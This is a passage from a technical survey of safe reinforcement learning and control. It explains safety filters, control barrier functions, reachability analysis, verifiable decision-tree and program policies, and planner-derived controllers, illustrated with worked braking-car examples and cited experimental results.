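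A safe set has to be control-invariant, meaning that admissible commands can keep the system in the set from any state in it. For the car, the states with d ≥ v²/10 form such a set, where d is the distance to the wall and v is the speed. Full braking reduces the distance to the wall exactly as fast as it reduces the stopping distance, so a car that starts in the set and brakes fully stays in it.

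The states in which the car stands still also form a control-invariant set, but a filter based on that set would never let the car move. Hsu and colleagues observe that it is usually easy to find a safe set but hard to find one large enough to be useful. The largest safe set, called the maximal safe set, is the continuous counterpart of a shield's winning region.

### Monitor, fallback and intervention

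Hsu and colleagues show that very different safety filters have the same three parts. A fallback policy, which earlier sections called a backup policy, can keep the system safe when it starts from certain states. A monitor checks whether the fallback could still do so after the proposed command. An intervention scheme replaces the command if the check fails.

The central theorem has two conditions. First, the monitor may approve a command only if, from every state that might follow, the fallback can keep the system safe under every disturbance in the model. Second, whenever the fallback's own command passes the monitor's check, the command that the filter executes must pass too. If these conditions hold and the fallback's command passes at the start, then by the theorem the system stays safe whatever the task policy proposes. The fallback may never have to act, because the filter only preserves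 the option of using it.

These conditions don't cover one case: an overcautious monitor could approve a command and then, one step later, reject even the fallback. The second condition would then no longer restrict what the filter does. The switching filters in the paper close this gap by executing the fallback anyway, since the previous approval already established that the fallback is safe from that state.

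A filter built on the maximal safe set needs to intervene only when a command would immediately take the system out of that set. Hsu and colleagues show that such a filter doesn't lower the best performance a safe policy can achieve. But for most robots nobody can compute this set, and the three constructions below involve different compromises.

### Reachability analysis

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis computes the maximal safe set directly. For every state, it finds the smallest distance from failure that the system will ever have if it uses the best commands against the worst disturbances. With time divided into steps, this value V satisfies

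V(x) = min{g(x), max_u min_w V(f(x, u, w))}.

Here g(x) is the current distance from failure, u is a command, w is a disturbance and f gives the next state. The safe states are those with V(x) ≥ 0. A program can start with V = g and apply the equation repeatedly until the values stop changing, much as the shield's loop repeats until there are no more states to remove.

Without disturbances, the car's value is V = d − v²/10. At 10 m/s and 18 metres from the wall, V is 8, because full braking would stop the car with 8 metres to spare.

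Few systems have such a simple formula, so the program usually stores V on a grid. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, did this for a small vehicle on a race track, described by two position coordinates, a heading, a speed and a turning rate. Their grid has 122 × 82 × 72 × 13 × 17 points, or about 159 million. A sixth variable with 50 grid points would raise the number to about 8 billion. Like Hsu and colleagues, they put the practical limit at about six variables.

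The designers must know the equations of motion, the limits on the commands and the bounds on the disturbances. Computing V on a grid also gives only an approximation, so a hard guarantee needs a margin for the numerical error.

Neural networks can approximate the value function V in larger systems. *Safety with Agency* (2025) describes a filter that learns its value function by interacting with a system, without access to the system's equations. But Hsu and colleagues point out that a filter with a learned value function has no safety guarantee, because the network may be wrong in some states.

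Even with an exact V, switching at the last moment can cause jerky motion. If the task policy keeps accelerating towards the wall, the system would alternate between the policy's command and full braking near the edge of the safe set.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function allows a smoother correction. It is a function h that is at least zero in the safe set and negative outside it. In every state of the set, some admissible command u must satisfy

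ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)),

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Deep inside the set, h may fall quickly. At the edge, where h = 0, it may not fall at all, so the system cannot leave.

For the car, take h = d − v²/10 and α(h) = h, with time in seconds. If u is the acceleration, then ḣ = −v − vu/5, and the condition becomes u ≤ 5(h/v − 1). At 10 m/s, the car may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² when the wall is 24 metres away. It may hold its speed but not accelerate at 20 metres, and it must brake fully at 10 metres. Full braking always satisfies the condition, so a permitted command exists everywhere in the set.

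The filter executes the permitted command closest to the requested one. At 18 metres, the limit is −1 m/s², so a request to accelerate at 2 m/s² becomes gentle braking. When there are several commands, such as steering and braking, the filter solves a small optimisation problem at every step:

minimise ‖u − u_task‖² subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

If the equations of motion and the limits on the commands are both linear in the commands, the safety filter's optimization problem is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve in real time even for a system with many state variables.

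The main difficulty is finding h, which requires the equations of motion and must satisfy the condition throughout the set. According to Hsu and colleagues, existing methods tend to work only for restricted classes of systems and scale poorly. When V is smooth, it is itself a valid barrier function, as in the car example, but computing it requires the grid again.

A common shortcut starts from the distance d alone. The rate of change of d depends on the speed, not directly on the commanded acceleration, so it doesn't contain the command. High-order barrier functions solve this by adding a condition on the speed v, such as v ≤ 2d. At 10 m/s, this condition treats a distance of 5 metres as safe, although the car needs 10 metres to stop. To keep meeting the condition from there, the car would have to brake at 20 m/s², four times what its brakes can deliver. Wang and colleagues found the same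 defect on their race track, where the set from this construction included many states outside the maximal safe set because the construction doesn't account for the limits on the commands.

The proof also assumes that the filter corrects the command continuously, but a real computer updates it at intervals. Suppose the designers choose α(h) = 2h and the filter updates every half second. At 10 m/s and 17 metres from the wall, the filter permits an acceleration of 2 m/s². Half a second later the car is moving at 11 m/s and needs 12.1 metres to stop, but only 11.75 metres remain. Hsu and colleagues note that practical filters usually enforce a stricter limit on the rate of change than the theory requires, to allow for such errors.

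### Predictive filters and the braking example

At each step, a predictive filter simulates the proposed command followed by the fallback policy. It approves the command if the simulated path avoids every failure and ends in a small set of states known to be safe, such as standstill. This avoids computing a large safe set in advance. Hsu and colleagues call the simplest version of this filter model predictive shielding.

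Suppose such a filter checks the car every half second, with full braking as the fallback. At 10 m/s, the task policy asks to accelerate at 2 m/s² until the next check. During that half second the car would travel

10 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 5.25 metres

and reach 11 m/s. Braking at 5 m/s² would then take 11²/(2 × 5) = 12.1 metres. The total is 17.35 metres, so the filter approves the request if the wall is 18 metres away and rejects it at 17 metres. After a rejection it brakes, which is safe because the previous check established that braking from this state would work.

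Suppose worn brakes deliver only 4 m/s². Stopping from 11 m/s then takes 15.125 metres, and the whole manoeuvre needs 20.375 metres. The filter still approves the request 18 metres from the wall, because its model uses the old braking value. Half a second later, 12.75 metres remain. The filter rejects further acceleration and brakes, but the car hits the wall at about 4.4 m/s. If the car had braked immediately from 10 m/s, it would have stopped after 12.5 metres, so the collision results from a command that the filter approved.

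Designers can prevent this by assuming the weakest braking the car might have. A filter that assumes braking of 4 m/s² rejects the request at 18 metres. On a car with good brakes, it also blocks harmless requests between 17.35 and 20.375 metres. If ice reduces the braking to 2 m/s², even this filter is unsound. Hsu and colleagues describe a safety guarantee as a statement of the conditions under which a certain failure won't happen, and somebody has to choose those conditions. Gurriet (2020), in *Applied Safety Critical Control*, reports that practical safety margins are typically empirical or rules of thumb, and that analytical guarantees are very difficult to transfer to real robots.

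Simulating one path takes little computation, even with many state variables. To account for uncertainty, the filter has to compute the forward-reachable set, which is all the states that could follow. Wang and colleagues explain that for some ways of describing these sets, the computation required grows polynomially with the number of variables instead of exponentially. However, the computed set is larger than the true one, and the excess can accumulate with every step, so the filter may reject safe commands.

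Other predictive filters plan a new backup trajectory at every step instead of following a fixed fallback. Tube-based model predictive control, for instance, finds a plan that keeps the first command as close as possible to the requested one and ends in a safe set under any disturbance included in the model. This permits more commands but requires much more computation. If the optimiser finds no plan in time, the filter can continue with the last one it found.

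A predictive filter requires a model, a fallback and a final safe set. The fallback can even be an unverified neural network, because the filter checks the fallback's path each time. A poor fallback makes the filter intervene often, but does not make it unsafe as long as the simulation includes everything that might happen.

The filter also doesn't always need a map. Hsu and colleagues prove that a robot in an unmapped building avoids collisions if the filter approves only commands that leave the robot able to stop within space it has already identified as free. The proof requires that the obstacles don't move, because a moving obstacle, such as a forklift truck, could hit the robot after it has stopped.

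*Backup-Based Safety Filters* compares model predictive shielding with two other methods that rely on a fallback, based on the set of states in which each method does not intervene in the task policy. One of those two, the backup barrier function, combines simulation with the smooth corrections described above. Wang and colleagues applied it to their race track, where the rules set a minimum speed and so forbid the vehicle from stopping. Their fallback slows the vehicle to nearly that speed while steering it away from the edge of the track.

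### When no command is safe

Sometimes no command passes the check. The system may have started outside the safe set, a disturbance may have pushed it out, or the requirements may conflict. Suppose a second rule forbids the car to brake harder than 3 m/s² because a lorry is following closely. At 10 m/s and 10 metres from the wall, the car can obey either rule but not both. The optimisation has no solution, but the filter must still send some command to the brakes. Braking as hard as possible reduces the impact with the wall, but the safety guarantee no longer applies.

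Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, rule out conflicting requirements before the robot moves. They check that at least one action satisfies all the rules for every possible observation and every history the shield may have stored, a property called realizability. This check may never finish if a rule refers to past values, so they accept only rules for which the present state and action fully determine the relevant next values.

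Kim and colleagues' main test is a simulated robot that finds its way around obstacles with lidar, a sensor that measures distances in a fixed number of directions. Some rules forbid movements that would cause a collision at the next step. Looking one step ahead is enough because the robot has no momentum. With only these rules, the robot moved back and forth without getting anywhere, so the researchers added another that forbids repeating a recent action in the same place. After enough attempts, that rule can leave the robot with no permitted action.

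Without the check, one version of the shield ran out of actions in 336 of 500 test episodes. Another version, which distinguished actions more finely, never ran out in 500 episodes, but the check showed that it still could.

Realizability does not ensure that the sensors detect every obstacle. Kim and colleagues also tested a policy that had no access to the lidar readings, and it collided in 78 per cent of runs. The collision rules reduced this to zero, but when they added the rule against repetition, 1 per cent of runs ended in a collision. Kim and colleagues attribute these collisions to the robot's incomplete view and say that more lidar beams would prevent them. They also list as an open problem the time needed to compute a safe replacement, which matters for a fast vehicle.

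Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, start from a controller that a theorem prover has checked. The controller allows several actions, and the proof covers all of them, using differential equations to describe the motion. Software then derives two monitors from the proof. The controller monitor identifies which actions the proof permits. The model monitor checks whether the last observed movement agrees with the equations. As long as they agree, every state the learner reaches is safe.

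That theorem doesn't guarantee that a permitted action exists, because the formal learning process ends if there is none. Designers have to establish separately that there is always one. In Fulton and Platzer's example, one car follows another, and their model always permits the follower to increase the gap.

If the model monitor detects a mismatch, the learner may choose any action. Fulton and Platzer argue that a wrong model no longer justifies the restriction. The protection therefore ends when something unexpected happens, as in the paradise state of a discrete shield. Fulton and Platzer also tried a version that rewards the learner for returning to states that the model describes. In simulations where a random disturbance pushed the cars closer together half the time, the number of starting positions that led to a crash fell from 41 to 34.

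Without disturbances, the learner trained with the monitors did not crash from any of 12,848 starting positions, while an ordinary learner crashed from 10,492. But the monitored learner lost track of the car in front from 12,375 of those positions. The proof covers only collisions, so the learner can be safe in that sense and still fail at the task by falling behind.

### Projection inside the network

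Projection replaces a command with the nearest permitted one. A filter normally does this outside the policy, so the neural network may keep proposing commands that the machine never executes. *Enforcing robust control guarantees within neural network policies* (Donti, Roderick and colleagues, 2020) makes the projection a layer of the network. The layer solves a convex optimisation problem, and every policy the network can represent satisfies the same conditions as a controller from robust control, a field that designs for worst-case disturbances. The projection therefore helps define the policy class. It also affects training, which a later section covers.

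Their guarantee concerns stability, meaning roughly that the system settles towards a desired state. It provides safety only if the region where it holds contains no failures. Conversely, a filter can prevent collisions while letting the car weave within its lane indefinitely. *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters* (Milios, Wabersich and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds stability conditions to predictive filters and demonstrates them in a driver-assistance scenario.

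In several simulated tasks, Donti and colleagues' policies performed better on average than existing robust controllers and were more stable in the worst case than networks trained without the projection.

### Automatic recovery in fighter aircraft

The US Air Force uses a safety filter in which the human pilot is the unverified controller. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) locates the aircraft by GPS and compares its projected path with a digital terrain database. It starts an automatic recovery at the last instant before a collision with the ground becomes unavoidable, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology*. It has the same structure as the braking filter, with a pull-up as the fallback.

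Flying into the ground accounts for 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths. The laboratory's page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, and states that it can prevent 98 per cent of such crashes. Lockheed Martin, in *Auto GCAS*, counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Jackman (2016), in *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot*, describes the rescue of one of these pilots, who had lost consciousness, as the fourth confirmed save. The system has also been used on the F-35 since 2019, and Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, expects it to protect more than 3,200 F-35s eventually.

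A working prototype existed in the mid-1980s, but according to NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, data storage was not advanced enough for operational aircraft. The Air Force began to install the system nearly 30 years later.

A proof about the pull-up could not show that the terrain database is correct, that GPS gives the right position or that the aircraft climbs as steeply as its model predicts. The laboratory cites flight testing and the service record as evidence for Auto GCAS. Defence Blog, a trade news site, reports that the pilot can also override the system, so even a perfect recovery calculation would not rule out every crash. The two counts of lives saved are good evidence that the filter prevents deaths, but they don't give its failure rate because they leave out unnecessary recoveries and crashes that happened despite the system.

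## Policy classes that are stable by design or simple enough to verify

Engineers can restrict the form of a controller instead of correcting its commands one at a time. The learner then searches only within a class such as stable controllers or short programs. In some of these classes, every member has the desired property, so it doesn't matter which one the learner picks. In others, only some members have it, but each is simple enough for software to check after training.

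### A class with a single number

Suppose a machine's deviation x from its target grows by 20 per cent per step if nobody corrects it, and a disturbance w of at most 0.1 in either direction also pushes it at each step. The controller applies a correction of −kx, where the learner chooses the number k, called the gain. The next deviation is

x′ = 1.2x − kx + w = (1.2 − k)x + w.

Every controller with k between 0.2 and 2.2 is stable, because |1.2 − k| is then below 1 and the deviation shrinks to zero when there are no disturbances.

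Suppose the machine must also stay within |x| ≤ 1. From x = 1, the worst next deviation is |1.2 − k| + 0.1, which is at most 1 only if the gain k is between 0.3 and 2.1.

A gain of 0.25 is stable but not safe. It gives x′ = 0.95x + w. If the machine starts on target and the disturbance stays at its maximum of 0.1, the deviation passes 1 at the fourteenth step and approaches 2. A learner restricted to stable gains could still pick 0.25 if the reward favoured it.

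When the gain k is limited to the range from 0.3 to 2.1, every policy in the class is safe in the model. The learner can search this class without an explicit constraint by setting k = 1.2 + 0.9·tanh(θ) and adjusting θ. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, every real θ gives a safe gain. The machine therefore stays safe during and after training, whatever the reward.

The proof depends on the growth factor of 1.2 and the disturbance bound of 0.1. If the engineers know only that the growth factor is constant and lies between 1.1 and 1.3, the safe range shrinks to gains between 0.4 and 2.0.

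### Stable neural controllers

Fixed-gain controllers form a very small class. The Youla parameterization, a classical result of control theory, covers every linear controller that stabilises a given linear system. It starts from a base controller that already stabilises the system and a model that predicts the next measurement. Another component, the Youla parameter, converts past differences between the actual and predicted measurements into an extra command. The combined system is stable as long as this component is stable.

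Suppose the base controller in the example has a gain of 1.2, which cancels the growth completely. If the model is exact, the surprise at each step equals the last disturbance. If the extra command is q times the surprise, the deviation is the latest disturbance plus q times the one before. It therefore never exceeds 0.1(1 + |q|), so the system is stable for every q.

If the extra command were q times the deviation, the system would follow x′ = qx + w, which grows without limit when |q| is above 1. The deviation contains the effects of earlier extra commands, so this component would react to its own output. The Youla design avoids this problem by computing the extra command from the surprises, which don't contain those effects.

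Stability again does not guarantee safety. Keeping |x| ≤ 1 requires |q| ≤ 9, but q = 20 is stable and lets |x| reach 2.1.

*React to Surprises* (Barbara, Wang et al., 2025) replaces q with a recurrent equilibrium network, a neural network with memory that is built to be stable for every setting of its parameters. Ordinary gradient methods can therefore train it without a stability constraint, just as they could adjust θ. The resulting large class of nonlinear controllers is called Youla-REN.

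They aim for a strong form of stability called contraction, in which any two runs with the same inputs converge exponentially, even if they start in different states. They also require that small changes in the inputs cause only proportionally small changes in behaviour. For linear systems, and for nonlinear systems whose state the controller observes fully, they prove that the Youla form includes every controller with these properties and no others.

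The result fails if the system is nonlinear, only partly observed by the controller and subject to unknown disturbances. Barbara and colleagues give a one-variable example in which two runs under the same constant disturbance never converge. For this case, they prove the weaker property that the runs stay within a tube whose width is proportional to the disturbance. A safety guarantee would also require calculating the width and showing that the tube contains no unsafe state.

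These theorems require considerable knowledge of the plant (the system being controlled). The designers need a base controller that already stabilises the plant and an observer, a model that estimates the plant's state from measurements and, when there are no disturbances, reproduces its behaviour exactly. Suppose the true growth factor in the example is 1.3, but the model uses 1.2. Each surprise then includes a tenth of the previous deviation, so the extra command again reacts to its own effects, and the system is now stable only if q lies between −10 and 9.

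Barbara and colleagues deal with model errors by limiting how strongly the network can react to surprises. In one simulation, a controller had to balance a pole on a cart, and the pole's mass could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.35 kilograms. Their policies stabilised it across this range and performed nearly as well as the best fixed controller designed for the exact mass. An unrestricted network added to the same base controller performed well with most masses but became unstable with light poles.

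Two further simulations show why a good training score is a poor substitute for the proof. In one, the training objective penalized only the size of the commands, so the best-scoring policy was to do nothing, which would have let the system become unstable. Youla-REN cannot represent that policy, and training found small commands that kept the system stable. In the other, policies without the guarantee seemed stable over the 100 seconds used in training but diverged in longer tests.

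Designing a base controller that works from every state can be difficult. *Characterizing all locally exponentially stabilizing controllers as a linear feedback* (2026) requires only a linear controller that works near the target. The stability guarantee therefore holds only near the target, and the paper leaves constraints and safety to future work.

### Learning only in the motions that safety leaves free

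In *Safe-To-Explore State Spaces*, Lundell, Krug and colleagues (2018) build safety into the policy class for a robot arm with seven joints. They rank obstacle avoidance above reaching and learn only the lower-ranked movement.

The method works because an arm can often move its joints without affecting a particular task. Suppose a hand is mounted on two sliding joints, and its position is the sum of their extensions. If one joint extends and the other retracts by a centimetre, the hand stays where it is. Such combined movements form the null space of the hand-positioning task. A learner that can choose only movements from this null space cannot displace the hand.

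For the real arm, a program solves a series of small optimisation problems at every step, one for each task, starting with the highest-ranked. Each solution gives the joint speeds that best fulfil that task without changing how well the higher-ranked tasks are fulfilled. The learned policy supplies the desired movement for the lowest-ranked task.

Lundell and colleagues tested the effect in a simulated reaching task with an obstacle. They ran ten trials in each of the three settings, with up to 300 attempts per trial.

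| Setting | Trials with a collision | Trials that learned to reach the target |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching only | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| With obstacle avoidance ranked above reaching | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| With obstacle avoidance, and the hand also confined to a plane | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Obstacle avoidance prevented the collisions but didn't help the robot learn. When its hand was also confined to a plane, the robot learned the task after an average of 84 attempts, although safety didn't require this restriction. Lundell and colleagues therefore call better sample efficiency a "side benefit" of their method. The restriction cut the policy's parameters from 747 to 98, but the researchers also set the exploration noise much lower, so the smaller search space may not explain the whole improvement.

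Ten trials per setting are too few to establish that collisions are impossible, so the safety claim depends on the method's design. Lundell and colleagues state that exploration cannot violate higher-ranked tasks. Their equations support a slightly weaker claim, because when no joint speeds fulfil a task, they allow it to be missed by the smallest possible amount. The learner cannot make such a violation worse, but the designers still have to show that the robot can always avoid obstacles. The obstacle geometry must also be correct, and the motors must execute the commanded speeds accurately.

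### Decision trees that a solver can check

A decision tree picks an action through a series of comparisons, such as "is the ball to the left of the paddle?". Trees are difficult to train directly by trial and error, so Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, first train a neural network and then copy its behaviour into a tree. Their algorithm, VIPER, works as follows:

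1. Run the current policy, starting with the network itself, and record the states it visits.
2. Ask the network which action it would take in each of these states, and add the answers to the data.
3. Draw a training sample that favours states in which a wrong action would lose a lot of reward.
4. Fit a tree to the sample, and return to step 1 with the new tree.

After a fixed number of rounds, the algorithm keeps the tree that performed best. Favouring the critical states makes the trees smaller. In the video game Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score, while a similar method without this weighting needed 7,967.

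Bastani and colleagues proved the strongest property for a toy version of Pong in which the player bounces a ball off walls with a paddle. A decision tree with 31 nodes played it perfectly in tests. To prove that the tree never loses, they used the invariant that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen must return there within a fixed number of steps. They then used Z3, a program that checks whether logical formulas with arithmetic can be satisfied, to search for a run that breaks this rule.

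Z3 found that if the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can move back and forth and miss it. The researchers corrected this by adding one decision at the top of the tree, and Z3 then proved that the repaired tree never loses. Making the paddle slightly longer also worked. Each check took less than five seconds.

The other proofs cover less. Z3 proved that the pole on a cart stays up for the first ten steps in a linear approximation of the physics. A separate calculation, using a more accurate approximation, proved that a three-node tree returns the cart and pole to rest from a small region around the balanced position. No model of the dynamics was available for Pong itself, so the researchers could compute only how far the observed state can change before the tree picks a different action, which doesn't show whether the tree picks good actions.

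The trees lost no reward in any of these tasks. In a harder simulation of a two-legged runner, a tree with 9,757 nodes earned about 4 per cent less reward than the network, but the researchers did not verify any of its properties. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best trade-off between size and performance, so smaller trees may perform just as well.

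### Policies written as programs

Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, search for a policy written in a small programming language. The designer supplies a sketch, a partial program that fixes the general form and leaves the search to fill in the conditions and numbers. For a simulated racing car, the sketch allowed a program to switch between several simple controllers, of a type common in industry, that combine the present error, the sum of recent errors and the error's rate of change. As in VIPER, a trained neural network guides the search.

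The resulting programs were short. One, which controls acceleration, contains a single condition and uses only two of the 29 sensors. The programs were slower than the networks, averaging 61.6 seconds per lap instead of 54.3 on the easier of two tracks and 158.9 seconds instead of 109.7 on the harder one. But they completed laps on four tracks they had not trained on, while the networks crashed on all four.

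Verma and colleagues proved that the acceleration command cannot jump by more than 0.49 if the engine speed readings have hardly changed over the last few steps, and they proved a similar limit for steering. They also proved that, for normal sensor readings, the steering command stays below about 101 in size and the acceleration command stays between about −55 and 53. They note that these bounds on size are not very useful here, because the simulator already limits commands to a much smaller range.

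Neither property implies that the car stays on the track, because both concern only the program. A proof about the car would also need a model of how the car moves.

### A program together with its proof

Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, include such a model. They look for a program that imitates a trained network and, at the same time, for an invariant which proves that the program is safe. The invariant is a polynomial E of the state variables that meets three conditions:

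- E is positive in every unsafe state.
- E is zero or negative in every starting state.
- E never increases from one step to the next while the program is in control.

A run therefore starts with E at or below zero and can never reach an unsafe state. In the one-variable example without disturbances, E(x) = x² − 1 meets all three conditions for any stable gain if the machine starts with |x| ≤ 1.

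A single linear formula may not be safe from every starting state. If the proof fails, the algorithm shrinks the region of starting states until it finds a formula and an invariant that work there. It then picks a starting state that no invariant covers yet and repeats. The finished program has one branch for each region, with the invariants as the branch conditions. The search may never end, but if it does, the program is safe in the model.

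This succeeded for all 15 systems tested, which had 2 to 18 state variables. Each program had one to four branches and took between 41 seconds and about 20 minutes to produce.

Zhu and colleagues use the program as the backup policy in a safety filter for the network. The program takes over whenever the network's command would move the system outside the invariant. The table shows six of the systems. The last two columns give the average number of steps each system needs to settle, so lower is better.

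| System | State variables | Branches | Failures of the network alone in 1,000 runs | Steps with network and backup | Steps with program alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motor | 3 | 1 | 0 | 11.9 | 12.2 |
| Pendulum | 2 | 3 | 60 | 44.2 | 58.6 |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 4 | 47 | 681.3 | 1,912.6 |
| Self-driving car | 4 | 1 | 61 | 145.9 | 513.6 |
| Eight-car platoon | 16 | 1 | 40 | 38.5 | 55.4 |
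| Oscillator with filter | 18 | 1 | 371 | 693.5 | 1,135.3 |

The program alone settled more slowly than the protected network in all 15 systems, taking up to 3.5 times as long. The backup prevented every failure of the network and usually intervened very few times. With the pendulum, it intervened 65 times in five million steps. The exception was the oscillator, where it intervened more than 93,000 times and increased the computing time by 21 per cent.

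The guarantee depends on how well the model represents the physics. Zhu and colleagues approximate continuous motion in steps of a hundredth of a second and replace some formulas with polynomials. They also assume engineers can get strict bounds on the disturbances by fitting normal distributions to data. A normal distribution has no upper limit, so a bound derived from one holds only with some probability, and the hard guarantee can be no stronger than that bound.

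This backup comes from a finished network, so it does not protect the training that produced it. REVEL, an algorithm that Anderson, Verma and colleagues published in 2020, extends the idea to training by alternating between two policy classes. It starts with a verified program and adds a network, which may act only while the program could still keep the system safe. After training improves the network, the algorithm searches for a new program that imitates the combined policy, verifies it, and uses it as the backup for the next round. No step requires a proof about the network, and exploration is safe as long as the model is sound.

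### Whether simplicity makes a policy safe

A controller with a gain of 0.25 is about as simple as a policy can be, but it still leaves the safe set. The 31-node tree for toy Pong would fit on a page, yet its designers didn't notice the flaw until the solver found it. On the cart-pole task, the network and the tree extracted from it both scored perfectly, but neither was stable. The researchers couldn't prove stability until they extracted a new tree from a different teacher, a standard controller with its own stability guarantee.

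Software can verify a policy that people cannot read. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that people cannot follow the computation of a deep VIPER tree, even though it consists of explicit rules. Bastani and colleagues nevertheless used a solver to analyse the 769-node tree for Pong at five states, in just under three seconds each. For a neural network, the verification tool Reluplex took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes at four of those states and did not finish within an hour at the fifth.

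Simple policies are easier to verify, but the guarantee comes from the verification. If engineers restrict a learner to small trees and then skip the check, they have only test results to rely on. These results are more informative when the policy class is small, for statistical reasons that a later section explains.

### Training a certificate beside the network

Engineers can also leave the network unrestricted and look for a proof about its behavior. Barrett, Henzinger and Seshia (2026), in *Certificates in AI*, call this approach certifiable machine learning, in which the system produces a result together with a certificate that others can check. For a controller, the certificate can be a function like E above or one of the barrier functions used in safety filters.

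The one-variable machine shows how this works for a network with command π(x). The machine stays within |x| ≤ 1 if |1.2x + π(x)| is at most 0.9 for every x between −1 and 1, because the disturbance adds at most 0.1. We can't test every x, but suppose we know that the network's output changes by at most 2 per unit change in x. Then 1.2x + π(x) changes by at most 3.2 per unit.

Engineers can now check 201 points at intervals of 0.01. Every x lies within 0.005 of one of them, so the expression differs from its value at that point by at most 0.016. If the expression's absolute value is at most 0.884 at all 201 points, the network is safe for every x. This is a hard guarantee within the model, whatever the network's internal structure.

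Here, the safe set was known in advance. In larger systems, engineers usually have to find one, and they can train a second network to represent the certificate until it meets the required conditions at a sample of states. A verifier then searches all states for one where a condition fails. If it finds one, the engineers add that state to the training data and repeat the process. Only a complete search that finds no counterexample proves safety, because a certificate that meets the conditions at every sampled state may still fail at others.

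This approach avoids any performance loss from restricting the policy's form, but verification is harder. With four state variables instead of one, a grid with the same spacing has about 1.6 billion points. In 2019, Zhu and colleagues found existing neural network verifiers ineffective for controllers that must stay safe indefinitely under complex dynamics, which was one reason they used programs. Because of its age, that finding is weak evidence about what verifiers can do now.

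The search for a certificate may also fail for a safe network if no function of the chosen form can prove it safe. Like any proof about a finished policy, a certificate doesn't cover the policies used during training. Restricting the search to a class in which every policy is safe covers those too.

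## Controllers derived from planners

A planner is a program that searches a model of the available actions for a sequence that leads from the present state to a goal. The resulting plan often fails on a real machine because the model leaves out details such as closed doors or slippery floors. Engineers can therefore keep several plans, or a program with some choices left open, and let a learner find the best remaining option by trial and error. The planner's output then defines the learner's search space. The learner's safety within that space depends on the test each option had to pass before the planner kept it.

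### Partial programs

In *Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines*, Parr and Russell (1997) let a programmer write the parts of a controller that are already clear and leave the rest to the learner. Their controllers consist of abstract machines, which are small programs that can call one another. Some planners similarly use a library of standard methods to break a large task into smaller ones. A machine has four types of state. An action state executes an action, a call state runs another machine, a stop state returns control to the calling machine, and a choice state lets the learner choose the next step.

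Their test problem is a maze with about 3,600 positions, in which each move has a 20 per cent chance of going sideways instead of in the intended direction. The top machine only chooses one of four directions. A second machine then follows the hallway until the next intersection and, at each obstacle, chooses among four strategies. Two of these back away from the obstacle and two follow the wall around it. Machines at the third level carry out the strategies.

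To find the best way to fill the gaps, Parr and Russell combine each state of the environment with each state of the machines. The learner has a decision to make only where the machine is in a choice state, so all other combinations drop out of the problem. They prove that the best policy for this reduced problem is also the best of all the policies consistent with the machines. A learner can work on the reduced problem directly. Each time it reaches a new choice, it updates its estimate for the previous one:

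Q([s, m], a) ← Q([s, m], a) + α(r + βV([t, n]) − Q([s, m], a)).

Here s and m are the states of the environment and the machine at the previous choice, and a is the option the learner took. The reward collected since then is r, the accumulated discount is β, and V([t, n]) is the estimated value of the best option at the new choice. The learning rate α sets the size of the update.

When the transition probabilities were known, a standard algorithm took 4,544 seconds to find the best policy for the full maze and 185 seconds for the reduced one. Building the reduced problem took another 866 seconds, so the total was less than a quarter of the original time. When the probabilities were unknown, the learner using the machines needed 270,000 iterations to reach a level that ordinary learning reached after 9 million. Parr and Russell point out that these savings reflect the knowledge the programmer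 put into the machines.

They make no claim about safety. Their "strict performance guarantees" concern reward. The solution is guaranteed to be the best in its class, and its computed value is the true expected value. For example, restricting a machine to moving right or down in a maze with 3,600 positions reduces the number of deterministic policies from 4³⁶⁰⁰ to 2³⁶⁰⁰, but the learner can still fall into a pit to the right of the start.

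Later work on such programs has the same aim. *A compact, hierarchical Q-function decomposition* (2012) says that hierarchical constraints on policies are meant to speed up learning. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) treats abstract machines as a forerunner of policies written as programs, which still need a separate proof, as the previous section explained.

### Plans merged into a partial policy

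DARLING, a method that Leonetti, Iocchi and Stone (2016) present in *A Synthesis of Automated Planning and Reinforcement Learning for Efficient, Robust Decision-Making*, generates the options automatically. It works in three steps:

1. A planner finds every plan whose length is at most μ times that of the shortest plan. Leonetti and colleagues use μ = 1.5 throughout.
2. A filter discards plans that contain unnecessary actions, such as loops. The program then merges the remaining plans into a partial policy, a table that lists, for each state, every action that at least one plan takes there.
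3. The robot picks only listed actions and learns from experience which of them cost least in the long run.

In a 20 × 20 grid, the shortest plan goes straight north for ten steps through a door. Merging all the plans within the length limit leaves the robot 53 of the 400 cells and 106 of the 1,526 actions. The longer plans matter because the model contains no costs. In the real grid, the cells along the wall have high costs and the door is often closed, so a longer route is better at first.

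Leonetti and colleagues make the model deliberately optimistic. They assume that doors are open unless the robot has evidence that they are closed, and they represent each uncertain action by a single outcome. They prove that if this outcome is favourable enough and the limit on cost is suitable, the simplified model keeps every action that a model with probabilities would have kept, which protects the learner from losing a good option. Choosing the most likely outcome instead doesn't always do this.

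If an action leads to a state that no plan predicted, the table may list no actions for that state. The robot then makes new plans from there and adds their actions to the table. Like the model monitor and the paradise state in earlier sections, this gives the learner more freedom exactly when the model has turned out to be wrong.

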